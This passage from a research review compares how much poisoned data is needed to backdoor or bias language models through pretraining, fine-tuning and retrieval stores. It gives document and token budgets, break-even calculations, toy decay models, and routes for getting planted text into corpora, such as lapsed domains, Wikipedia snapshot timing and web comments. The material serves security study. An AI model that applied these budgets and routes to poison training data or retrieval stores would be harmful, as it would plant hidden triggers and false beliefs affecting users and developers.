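In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran the pretraining experiment closest to corrupting an answer in a retrieval store. They tested whether short question-and-answer texts could make a model favour one company over a rival, using three pairs of companies that made cars, aircraft and vaccines. They also estimated how much planted text reaches a corpus.

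Their models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the probabilities a model gave to two answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped. Clean models preferred the attacker's company 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, before and after clean instruction tuning.

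| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.01% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.01% | After tuning, 0.1% | Share of the effect kept at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 25% |
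| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before tuning, the effect at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, grew with model size, from 3.0 points to 11.2. The larger models also trained on more text, so the same rate meant more poison. Most of the difference disappears when comparing models that trained on similar amounts of poison. The smallest model shifted by 9.5 points after about 260,000 poisoned tokens (a rate of 0.01%), and the largest shifted by 11.2 after about 520,000 (a rate of 0.001%). At every size, the shift levelled off near 20 points once a model had trained on a few million poisoned tokens.

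So the amount of poison predicts the result better than its share of the training data does, as it did for the gibberish backdoor. The planted texts averaged about 38 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so a ten-point shift would take roughly 5,000 to 10,000 of them. Even the full 20-point shift only moves the model from near indifference to preferring the planted company about 70% of the time. Graf and colleagues compared probabilities and did not measure how often a user would see a biased recommendation.

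Instruction tuning removed most of this effect, and more of it in larger models. The two largest models kept under 15% of the shift at the highest rate, though the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about a fifth at the two lower rates. The remaining two or three points may be noise, because each company pair had only 20 test questions. When the poisoned texts had no question and answer labels, the 1.3-billion-parameter model ended up with no measurable bias towards the planted company (−0.3 points).

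This disagrees with the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that planted beliefs persisted through both instruction tuning and preference training. Graf and colleagues used more poison per comparison, so too little poison can't explain the difference. Both studies poisoned 0.1% of the corpus, but Zhang and colleagues spread it over as many as 100 comparisons, at about a million tokens each, while Graf and colleagues put about 50 million tokens into one. The studies also used different instruction data and learning rates, and either could matter. Whether a planted preference survives post-training is unresolved for now, and the 2026 results are less favourable to an attacker.

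### False facts

Two further studies planted false facts in models that had already finished pretraining, by continuing to train them on a small additional corpus. Developers use continued training to update a model with recent text. The studies give the clearest counts of poisoned documents needed to change a single fact. Those counts don't apply to pretraining from scratch, because in continued training the false statements make up a much larger share of the training text and little or no clean text follows them.

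In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters on false statements about countries' capitals. With 1,000 statements per fact, the models preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. With 500, the two smallest models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Reliably replacing a well-known fact in those models therefore takes between 500 and 1,000 statements.

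The false fact had much less effect on decisions that depended on it. Tian and Rizoiu used a guessing game where a fixed program picked a capital from eight options, using only the model's yes-or-no answers. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often when the model was trained on false statements than when it was trained on true ones. An attacker who wants to change a model's decisions may need more poison than one who only wants it to state the falsehood.

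Their second test used real misinformation from Facebook posts that greatly exaggerated the number of people arrested for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of a 256,000-token corpus, and then asked it about the fires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of its 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the 15 were answers to questions that didn't mention arson.

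True statements about the same subject seem to counteract the poison. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on a mixture of true and false versions of the same facts. The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27% to 33% of the time when 50% were false, and over 55% of the time when 90% or more were false.

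Raising the false share in a corpus of fixed size also adds false statements and removes true ones, so the experiment can't separate these effects. It does show that false statements had little influence when true statements on the same questions outnumbered them nine to one. Clean text never contains a gibberish backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't counteract the backdoor in this way. Planting a false claim about the length of the Nile, which many pages in the corpus contradict, may therefore take far more poisoned documents than the number measured for a backdoor.

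### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In the agent study by Hu and colleagues, attack success rose with model size in every comparison that used the stronger poison design, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the effect. It is unclear which result applies to commercial models, since they may be hundreds of times larger than any of these.

The experiments differ in several ways that could reverse the trend. Hu and colleagues trained every model size on the same corpus, and therefore on the same poison. Graf and colleagues scaled the corpus with the model, so their largest model saw 20 times as much poison as their smallest at the same poisoning rate. This makes their result more surprising, since the extra poison should have helped the attack survive. The two studies' model sizes overlap only around a billion parameters, and a trend that holds below that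 size might not hold above it.

The most likely reason is that post-training affects the two attacks differently. The agent backdoor depends on a trigger that never appears in clean data, so post-training doesn't correct it, and a larger model may be better at remembering a rare association. A preference between two companies appears in ordinary conversation, where instruction tuning can change it. Graf and colleagues don't suggest a cause for the decline with model size, but larger models may also learn more from the same clean examples.

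The studies also measure success differently. Counting a success if any of 32 attempts works turns small probabilities into higher rates and reveals differences between models that a single attempt would hide. In the agent study, the smallest model took the unwanted action in 0.7% of single attempts with the ordinary-text trigger, and its rate of at least one success in 32 attempts ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% across seeds. Results from three model sizes with this much variation support an upward trend but can't establish its shape.

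Other results leave open how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning. In the 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, larger models were more likely to repeat their prompts after a trigger, but the other attacks showed no clear pattern with size. In the general-damage experiments by Halder and colleagues, both the constant C and the exponent a in their power law rose with model size. A higher constant means more damage at high poison rates, but a higher exponent means that the damage shrinks faster as the poison becomes rarer. We therefore can't tell from their curves which size of model would be damaged more at the low rates a real attacker could reach.

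For simple backdoors, the evidence indicates that training a larger model on more text gives no protection during pretraining. Protection would have to come from post-training or from keeping poisoned documents out of the corpus. The largest model trained from scratch in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest that also went through post-training had 7 billion. Anthropic says it remains unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for bigger models or more harmful behaviours.

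## Why the count can matter more than the fraction in training

A planted passage in a retrieval store competes only with texts on the same question, whereas in training every clean document updates the same parameters as the poison. In the largest run by Souly and colleagues, clean tokens outnumbered poisoned ones by about 600,000 to one. Even that much clean text mostly doesn't remove a backdoor, because it almost never contains the trigger.

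### What clean text does to a rare trigger

Training on a partly poisoned corpus minimises a weighted average of two errors. Halder and colleagues write it as

L = (1 − ε) × L_clean + ε × L_poison

where ε is the poison rate and each L measures how badly the model predicts that kind of text. If both kinds of text bear on the same prediction, such as the name of the longest river, no model can fit both, and ε settles the compromise. A rare trigger is different. Clean text neither teaches what follows the trigger nor contradicts it, so a model can fit both kinds of text at once. The best solution then includes the backdoor whether ε is 1% or 0.0001%.

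The poison rate ε still affects how quickly training reaches that solution. On average, each update pushes toward the backdoor in proportion to ε, so the total push over T updates is proportional to ε × T, and therefore to the number of poisoned documents. With twenty times as much clean text, the average push is twenty times weaker but the run is twenty times longer, so the total stays the same.

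This argument is idealised, but measured results are close to it. In the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama fine-tuning runs, squaring the size of the training set adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed.

The argument leaves out forgetting. The backdoor shares parameters with everything else the model learns, so updates on clean text can weaken the backdoor even if nothing in that text contradicts it. Whether the count still determines the outcome depends on how much of the backdoor is lost before training ends.

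### A toy model of gain and decay

A small model makes the two cases easy to compare. It is an illustration with invented constants, not a fit to any experiment. Each exposure to a poisoned document adds g to the strength of the planted association, and the association decays at a rate λ per training step. An exposure s steps before the end has shrunk to g·e^(−λs). Adding up N exposures spread evenly over T steps gives

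strength ≈ N·g·(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

The product λT measures how much forgetting happens during the run. If g is 0.02 and the backdoor works once its strength reaches 4, the attack needs 200 exposures when there is no forgetting.

| λT | Time for an association to halve | Exposures needed | Exposures needed if the corpus doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 times the length of the run | About 210 | About 220 |
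| 2 | 35% of the run | About 460 | About 815 |
| 10 | 7% of the run | About 2,000 | About 4,000 |

When λT is small, the strength is close to N·g, so only the count N matters. When λT is large, the strength is close to (N/T)·(g/λ), so the poison's rate N/T matters instead, because the effect of early exposures has faded by the end of training.

The results of Souly and colleagues look like the top row but could also fit something nearer the middle row. Their standard corpora grew about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest. If λT were 2 in the largest run, it would be about 0.09 in the smallest, and the toy model's requirement would rise 2.2-fold between them. Since 100 documents always failed and 250 always worked, a true requirement that rose from 110 to about 240 would have produced the same results. Their runs at a fixed model size used at most 80 billion tokens, too few to show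 much of this decay.

### How real models forget

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, directly measured how a model gains and loses factual knowledge. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open language model, from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about invented people and events. In one test, they inserted the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart. The model gave the correct completion a higher probability after each exposure, but that probability then fell until the next one. Nothing in the clean text repeated or contradicted the invented facts, so they are a fair stand-in for a rare trigger, although learning a fact is not the same as learning a backdoor.

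Like the fading of the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, the forgetting was fast at first and then slower. Each tenfold increase in later steps removed a similar share of the gain, so the forgetting wasn't exponential.

Adding this kind of forgetting to the toy model changes how the requirement grows. In the table, an exposure is assumed to lose either a tenth or a fifth of its effect with each tenfold increase in the number of steps since it occurred.

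| Length of run | Exposures needed, losing a tenth | Exposures needed, losing a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | About 310 | About 700 |
| 100,000 steps | About 370 | About 2,300 |
| 1 million steps | About 450 | About 23,000 |

With the slower forgetting, a run 100 times longer needs 45% more poison. With the faster forgetting, nothing learned from a poisoned example survives beyond 100,000 steps, so in longer runs the poison needed grows in proportion to run length, and the fraction matters rather than the count. The slopes that Chang and colleagues fitted are mostly around a fifth or steeper. They infer a "learnability threshold", an interval between repetitions beyond which a fact never accumulates, however long training lasts. They caution that the threshold is a theoretical estimate and probably differs between facts.

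The threshold also depends on how developers train. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure raised the probability more, but the gain disappeared dozens of times sooner, measured in tokens. Developers usually pretrain in large batches, which should help a backdoor last when its poisoned examples are spread thinly.

The toy model also lets strength grow without limit, but gains in real models level off. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter open model, only on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model believed 8% of the facts after one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. Past a certain point, more documents added little, even with no clean text in the training data.

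### Updates that contain poison

Souly and colleagues suggest that the relevant count may be the number of updates rather than the number of documents. They hypothesise that an attack needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, where each step updates the model's parameters using one batch.

In the Pythia runs, each batch held 1,024 sequences. Malicious sequences made up 10%, 25% or 50% of a poisoned batch, and poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth. Spacing the batches out made little difference, but the attack needed more poisoned sequences when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. A thousand poisoned sequences fill about ten batches at the lowest share and only two at the highest, so at the higher share the model gets fewer updates from the same poison. This probably matters because common optimisers limit how far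 a single update can move the parameters, so 500 poisoned sequences in one batch don't move them 500 times as far as one would.

The researchers left the hypothesis for future work, and they saw the effect only when many poisoned sequences shared a batch, which rarely happens when poisoned documents are scattered. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, pretraining took about 127,000 updates, so 2,500 scattered documents would appear in roughly one update in 50.

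The same experiments suggest that the number of poisoned updates isn't the whole explanation. At the highest dose, about 500,000 documents, nearly every update contained poison. At a tenth of that dose, about a third of updates would still have contained poison, but the attack success rate fell from 20.0% to 0.8%. Those figures come from single runs, though, and post-training may have removed weak backdoors.

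Clean data seen before the poison can also make a backdoor harder to learn. The 20 poisoned examples that failed at the end of Llama's fine-tuning were enough at the start. The attack also needed fewer poisoned examples when 1,000 clean examples came before them instead of about 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, the toy model doesn't predict it, and earlier clean text made no such difference in the Pythia tests.

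### When clean examples strengthen a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* describes a backdoor that worked only when clean data was added. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for prompts from a user with a particular name. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, it answered 72% of the named user's questions in German and none of anyone else's.

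The extra training steps don't explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for just as long produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4% German. In a set of 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

The paper's explanation is that poisoned lists alone leave the cause ambiguous. The name and the number task always appear together, and the model attributes the German to the task. Clean lists show the task without the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. A simple regression model expresses this as

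L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here L is the share of the German habit that reaches ordinary conversation, n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task. The model's resistance to attributing the habit to the task is a, and its resistance to attributing it to the name is c. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. With 500 poisoned examples and the same clean data, L is 0.25, so a minimum count still applies. In the experiments, the habit appeared from about 500 poisoned examples.

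This mechanism needs clean examples that look like the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. When the researchers used general instruction data instead, the German output disappeared. Most web text is also unrelated to any given backdoor, so the effect may matter little in pretraining, where nobody has tested it. The effect is more likely in fine-tuning, where many examples share a format.

It also fits the results of Pallakonda and colleagues. In their work, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the hidden command, and the ratio of poisoned to matching benign examples determined whether it learned when to use the command.

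### Where the fraction decides

The fraction matters again when training on clean text counteracts the poison. The clearest example is the general degradation that Halder and colleagues measured in models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. Their poison was gibberish or text that switched language, in amounts large enough to change the models' predictions on clean text, and clean training works against that change at every step.

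Their proof that damage should grow with the square of the poison rate has a simple source. At the clean optimum, the error is at its minimum, so a small shift in the parameters barely raises it. Poison shifts the parameters in proportion to ε, and the error rises with the square of the shift. The regression model they built to explain why the measured exponents departed from 2 has two regimes:

- Where each feature has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned example can badly corrupt it, and ε determines how many features are hit. The exponent is q/(q + 2), where a smaller q means that extreme examples are more common.
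- Where each feature has many clean examples, the poison is diluted everywhere, and the exponent is 2 − 2/q.

For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison tenfold would reduce the damage about threefold in the scarce-data regime and tenfold in the ample one. The experiments are weaker evidence for the fraction than the theory is, because the fraction and the count rise together within one model and one training budget. Halder and colleagues call for further experiments at low poison rates, so their curves can't be extended down to the rates that backdoors need.

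A similar logic applies to beliefs that clean text contradicts. A model that fitted its training text perfectly would give a false answer with a probability equal to the share of statements that were false, however many there were in total. The results of Churina and colleagues come fairly close to this. They classed 25% to 35% of replies as ambiguous. Among the rest, roughly a tenth were false when 10% of the statements were false, a little under half when 50% were, and around 85% when 90% or more were. These results agree with the argument but don't test it, because the size of the corpus was fixed. During training, models kept giving the true answer for long stretches and then flipped within a few checkpoints.

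A fixed number of poisoned documents can also become insufficient if long clean training follows the last one. In the toy model, 250 exposures in quick succession give a strength of 5, which falls below the threshold of 4 after about a third of the time the strength takes to halve. With 500 exposures, it stays above the threshold for 1.3 halving times, and lasting each further halving time takes twice as much poison. Clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor in this way when all of Llama's poisoned examples came first. After about 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

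Poisoned documents scattered through pretraining mostly avoid this. If 250 land at random, the stretch of clean data after the last one averages about 0.4% of the run, or about a billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

### Larger models and the limits of the tests

A fixed count could also work at every size because larger models learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work for this without measuring it separately, but Chang and colleagues measured it. Each exposure raised the probability of an invented fact more in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 1-billion one. The increase was no greater at 1.5 trillion tokens into pretraining than at 170 billion. In the toy model, the required count is inversely proportional to g, so doubling g would cancel a doubling of the count caused by decay.

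The evidence is much less clear for harder behaviours. Hu and colleagues ran extra tests in which most models trained on a corpus matched to their size. With 250 documents, no finished agent at any of the three sizes took the unwanted action. The ordinary-text trigger also failed with 2,500 documents at the two smaller sizes. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was as follows.

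| Parameters | Corpus, in tokens | Poison rate | ASR after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

These results don't consistently rise or fall with the poisoned fraction or the model's size, and they differ even though a constant count should have made them similar. Each comes from a single run, and results varied widely between seeds elsewhere in the study, so the table isn't enough to determine which rule applies.

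Hu and colleagues expect production models, which are orders of magnitude larger than theirs, to be at least as vulnerable, but they call this an open question. Suppose a developer trains on 13 trillion tokens, 50 times the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used, and nothing else changes. In the toy model, if λT was 0.1 in their largest run, the attack would need about 1,000 exposures instead of about 210. If λT was 2, it would need 20,000 instead of about 460. Their experiments are consistent with either value of λT.

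## The three budgets in the same units

Researchers measure poisoned data in passages per question for a retrieval store, examples for a fine-tuning set, and documents or shares of tokens for a pretraining corpus. Comparing the three requires a common unit, and the poison rate gives the most misleading comparison, even though it seems the natural choice.

### Why nearly equal fractions mean little

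Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each Natural Questions target, or 0.00019% of a store of 2,681,468 texts. Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents for their 13-billion-parameter model, or 0.00016% of its training tokens. Judging by these rates alone, the two attacks take about the same effort.

Yet 250 documents is fifty times as many as five passages, and the gap in tokens is larger. A PoisonedRAG passage combines a claim of about 30 words with the question, roughly 60 tokens in total, so five passages come to about 300 tokens. The 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens, about 1,400 times as many.

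The rates agree only because of which experiments we compared. Zou and colleagues also planted five passages per question in a store of 21,015,324 Wikipedia texts, where they made up 0.000024% of the store. The attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions targets was 95%, against 97% in the smaller store. In the smallest standard run by Souly and colleagues, the same 250 documents were 0.0035% of the tokens. Depending on which two experiments we pick, the pretraining rate ranges from slightly below the retrieval rate to almost 150 times as high.

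Souly and colleagues needed at most 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. In a set of 100,000 examples, that is 0.09%, more than 500 times the pretraining rate. Fine-tuning therefore requires by far the highest poisoning rate of the three routes, but only about a third as many poisoned items as pretraining.

The two rankings conflict because the denominator of a poison rate is mostly text that has little to do with the attack.

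### The budgets side by side

The table has two columns for pretraining because the gibberish backdoor alone would make poisoning at that stage look easier than it is. The other column covers the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues, a harder behaviour that went through full post-training.

| | Retrieval store | Fine-tuning set | Pretraining, gibberish backdoor | Pretraining, agent backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
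| Items needed | 5 passages per question, or 1 with less reliable success | 50–90 examples for an ASR above 80% | 250 documents (100 failed) | About 500,000 documents for an ASR of 10.5% or 92.7%, depending on the trigger |
| Tokens | About 300 for five passages | Perhaps 5,000–9,000 | 420,000 | About 100 million |
| Poison rate | 0.00019% of texts | 0.05–0.09% of the largest set, 5–9% of the smallest | 0.00016% of tokens in the largest run, 0.0035% in the smallest standard run | 0.1% of tokens |
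| What the budget buys | One false answer to one question | Answers in German whenever the trigger appears | Gibberish whenever the trigger appears | An unwanted action on some attempts when the trigger appears |
| How long it lasts | Until someone removes the passage or better texts outrank it | Until later training corrects it | Unknown after post-training | Through instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning |
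| Largest scale tested | 21 million texts | 100,000 examples | 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
| Post-training included | Yes, finished models gave the answers | The poison enters during post-training, and the main tests added no training after it | No | Yes |

The token figure for fine-tuning is an estimate based on about 100 tokens per example. Souly and colleagues don't report the length of their examples, but they told the model to answer briefly. In the agent success rates, a request counts as a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

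The last row affects how far we can trust the other rows. Five passages are a complete budget for the systems that Zou and colleagues tested, because no later training stage can undo them, whereas the 250 documents cover only pretraining.

### The break-even point

Zhang and colleagues, who designed CorruptRAG, treat each target question as independent of the others, with its own poisoned text. The cost of a retrieval attack then rises in proportion to the number of questions:

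passages planted = questions targeted × passages per question

A backdoor needs the same number of poisoned items however many prompts it is used on, because one trigger works on any prompt. A retrieval attacker plants passages for each question, so with enough questions they plant as many items as an attacker who poisons training data. For the gibberish backdoor, the totals are equal at 50 questions with five passages each, or 250 questions with one.

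| Training attack | Items planted | Break-even at five passages per question | Break-even at one passage per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers, fine-tuning | 90 | 18 questions | 90 questions |
| Gibberish, pretraining | 250 | 50 questions | 250 questions |
| Agent action, pretraining | 500,000 | 100,000 questions | 500,000 questions |

These figures ignore how often the attack succeeds. Including the success rate favours using fewer passages per question. With 250 passages, an attacker who uses five per question and succeeds 97% of the time would produce about 48 false answers. At one per question, PoisonedRAG's passages would change 44% to 54% of answers if the system retrieved them, or 110 to 135 answers. At the 84% to 98% success rates that Zhang and colleagues report for CorruptRAG, the total would be 210 to 245.

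Extra passages seem to add even less against research agents, which gather documents and write up a conclusion. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six combinations of agent framework and language model, and none reached the false conclusion without planted documents. One misleading document per task raised the average rate of false conclusions to 54.7%. The rate peaked at 61.0% with three documents and was 58.3% with five. At those rates, an attacker with 250 documents would cause about 137 false conclusions by planting one per task and about 29 by planting five.

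The break-even point also depends on the unit. The 250 pretraining documents contain enough tokens for about 7,000 PoisonedRAG passages, which would cover 1,400 questions at five passages each or 7,000 at one. Both figures are 28 times the break-even point counted in items. Items are probably the better unit for an attacker whose main difficulty is getting each text into the collection, since language models make writing easy. Tokens would matter more if a filter or a site limited the length of each text.

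The number of poisoned passages a retrieval attack needs does not have to rise in proportion to the number of questions it targets. *UniC-RAG* (2025) presents an attack that optimises each passage for a group of questions, so that the system retrieves the same passage for all of them. If one passage covered ten questions, the break-even point would rise from 250 questions (at one passage per question) to 2,500. How well this works depends on the retriever. The all-purpose passages that Li and colleagues tested did well against Contriever and poorly against most newer retrievers.

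### A backdoor and a false answer are different goods

The break-even calculation assumes that a gibberish backdoor is worth the same as some number of false answers, but attackers would want them for different purposes. A false answer works without a trigger, but the attacker has to guess what people will ask, which a backdoor doesn't require.

A fairer comparison would use both routes to plant the same false fact. For the training route, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025, *Believe It or Not*) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on synthetic documents describing a world in which one false claim was true. Their standard recipe used 40,000 such documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. When they varied the amount, the false belief began to take hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens.

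That is between 400 and 10,000 times as many items for one false fact as the one to five passages needed in retrieval. Tian and Rizoiu's figure of 500 to 1,000 statements per capital city, for models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, is lower but still at least 100 times the retrieval budget. The training budget also grows with the number of false facts, since each needs its own documents. So for false answers alone, poisoning the training data may never take as few items as poisoning retrieval, however many questions the attacker targets. The 250-document figure beats retrieval at 250 questions only because it is for an attack that doesn't aim for false answers.

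Slocum and colleagues trained a finished model on text that was half poison, with no clean training afterwards. Like Tian and Rizoiu's figure, theirs is therefore not a pretraining budget, and it is probably too low for one.

A false belief learned in training may also be more useful to an attacker than a retrieved one. Slocum and colleagues compared training on the documents with putting the same false fact in a system prompt (text placed ahead of the user's message). Models given the prompt used the fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on the documents usually defended it through several rounds of argument, except when it contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity. A retrieved passage, like a system prompt, is part of the model's input, so a user who pushes back might get the true answer more easily than from a trained model. This is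 only an inference, because Slocum and colleagues didn't test retrieved passages.

### Half a million tokens, two results

Even within pretraining, similar amounts of poisoned text can come from very different numbers of documents. The 250 long documents that Souly and colleagues used totaled 420,000 tokens, and the 2,500 short ones that Hu and colleagues planted at a poison rate of 0.0005% totaled about 500,000.

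The 250 documents reliably produced gibberish, but after post-training the agent took the unwanted action on only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. With a single attempt, the rate was 0.07%. Hu and colleagues also tried placing the trigger differently in the same requests and got 1.7% with 32 attempts, so the weak result doesn't seem to depend on the trigger's position.

Measurements at each stage of training don't show post-training weakening the backdoor. The 32-attempt rate was 0.1% after pretraining, 0.6% after instruction tuning, 0.3% after preference training and 1.4% at the end. Each rate represents only a handful of requests out of 1,000 in a single run, so the differences mean little. The pretraining rate may also be low because the model hadn't yet learned the agent's format. Still, the backdoor was weak at every stage, which suggests the harder behaviour as a cause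 as much as post-training.

Hu and colleagues also found that 250 documents had no effect on any finished agent. This may not contradict the 250-document result, because their documents held only about 50,000 tokens in total, and Souly and colleagues had already failed with 100 documents that held 168,000. Neither team varied document length while holding everything else fixed, so we don't know whether a long document has more effect than a short one.

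### Both routes in one study

Most comparisons between routes draw on studies by different research teams, with different models and definitions of success. *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues, 2026) is a rare exception that tested both routes on models that generate proteins. Its counts can't be carried over to chatbots, but they show how much a budget can vary within one study.

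For retrieval, the researchers used a system that fetches 16 records from a store of 712,248 for each request. They tested 100 requests and planted one record for each. The planted record reached the top 16 for 58% of requests when the requests followed the fixed template of the store's own descriptions, and for 97% when the requests were in ordinary language. A record about an unrelated subject never reached the top 16.

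The template made the difference because it made the genuine records look more like the request. The sixteenth-ranked record, which a planted one has to beat, had a similarity score of 0.93 for templated requests and 0.83 for ordinary ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Competition from similar genuine records also explains why planted records did better when the researchers shrank the store, since many of the records they removed were close matches to the request.

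When the planted record was among the 16 the system retrieved, the output changed for 62% of requests, whether templated or ordinary. Multiplying this by the retrieval rates gives a changed output for about 36% of all templated requests and 60% of all ordinary ones. The output contained what the attacker wanted for about 11% of all templated requests and 20% of all ordinary ones.

Koilakos and colleagues also planted 1,500 all-purpose records without knowing the requests. At least one reached the top 16 for 14% of templated requests and 60% of ordinary ones. If those shares held for a larger set of requests, the all-purpose records would reach more requests per planted record than one record written for each request once the attacker was targeting roughly 2,400 ordinary requests, or 6,200 templated ones. For smaller sets, one record per request reaches more requests per planted record, provided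 the attacker knows the requests.

The pretraining experiments used two models of about 300 million parameters, each trained on 12 billion tokens. When poisoned examples made up a steady 1% of the training data, the models learned the backdoor after about 5,000 to 12,500 of them. When most of the poison came late in training, they learned it after between 200 and about 1,000 poisoned examples.

The even schedule needed more examples even though its poison rate was far higher. In the late-loaded run where the backdoor appeared at 200 examples, poison was only about 0.013% of the data the model had trained on by then. A likely reason is that models on the even schedule had learned less when the backdoor appeared, having completed 4% to 11% of their training, compared with 13% to 29% on the late-loaded one. Koilakos and colleagues also suggest that longer prior training helped. The high counts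 may therefore partly reflect how quickly examples accumulated while the models were still learning the basics.

Each of these counts is the number of poisoned examples the model had seen when the backdoor first worked at least half the time. They aren't complete attack budgets, because more poison kept arriving until training ended. The full runs contained 117,629 poisoned examples on the even schedule and 11,723 on the late-loaded one. The researchers didn't post-train the models or test whether a run with only 200 poisoned examples in total would have worked.

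At one record per request, the pretraining counts put the break-even point between 200 and 12,500 requests. Most of that sixtyfold range comes from the schedule, which attackers don't control if they only contribute records to a public database.

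## From documents needed to pages planted

The budgets so far count items already inside the data, because in nearly all of these studies the researchers put them there. An attacker on the open web can't do that, because a crawler or a filter may leave the planted page out. If each planted page has an inclusion probability p, an attacker who wants n items in the data must plant about

pages to plant ≈ n / p

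At a p of 10%, planting about 2,500 pages gets an average of 250 documents into a corpus, so the attacker would fall short of 250 about half the time. Aiming for an average of 285 makes a shortfall unlikely and takes about 14% more pages. This assumes that each page succeeds or fails independently. If a single filter rule removes everything written in the same style, the pages all fail together, and planting more of them doesn't help.

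For fine-tuning sets, p depends on access to a contractor and on how closely reviewers read the data, and researchers know little about either. They have estimates of p for pretraining and web search.

### Early routes that almost guaranteed inclusion

Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could get poison into a large dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker would do it and found two routes with a p close to 1.

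The first attack exploited datasets of captioned images that publish only a list of web addresses, leaving each user to download the images. Some addresses were on domains whose registration had lapsed, so anyone who bought one would control what later users downloaded from it. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined, depending on the dataset.

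The second route was Wikipedia, which periodically publishes snapshots that developers train on. Moderators usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a randomly timed edit rarely reaches a snapshot. If a bad edit lasted five minutes and snapshots came monthly, the chance would be about 1 in 8,600. But the snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was captured.

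Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a digital fingerprint of every file so that users could detect a changed image, and six of the ten datasets adopted the fingerprints. The researchers also proposed randomising or delaying Wikipedia's snapshots.

Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open pretraining corpus. That small share matters much less if a few hundred poisoned documents are enough, since Wikipedia has millions of articles. A better reason to look beyond Wikipedia is that the maintainers of a single source can close a loophole, as those of the image datasets did.

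### Comments on ordinary web pages

Graf and colleagues estimated p for comments posted on other people's websites. They sampled 181,857 pages from a 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in open pretraining corpora. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in the stored copies with planted comments of about 38 words each. They ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3.

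| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.7% |
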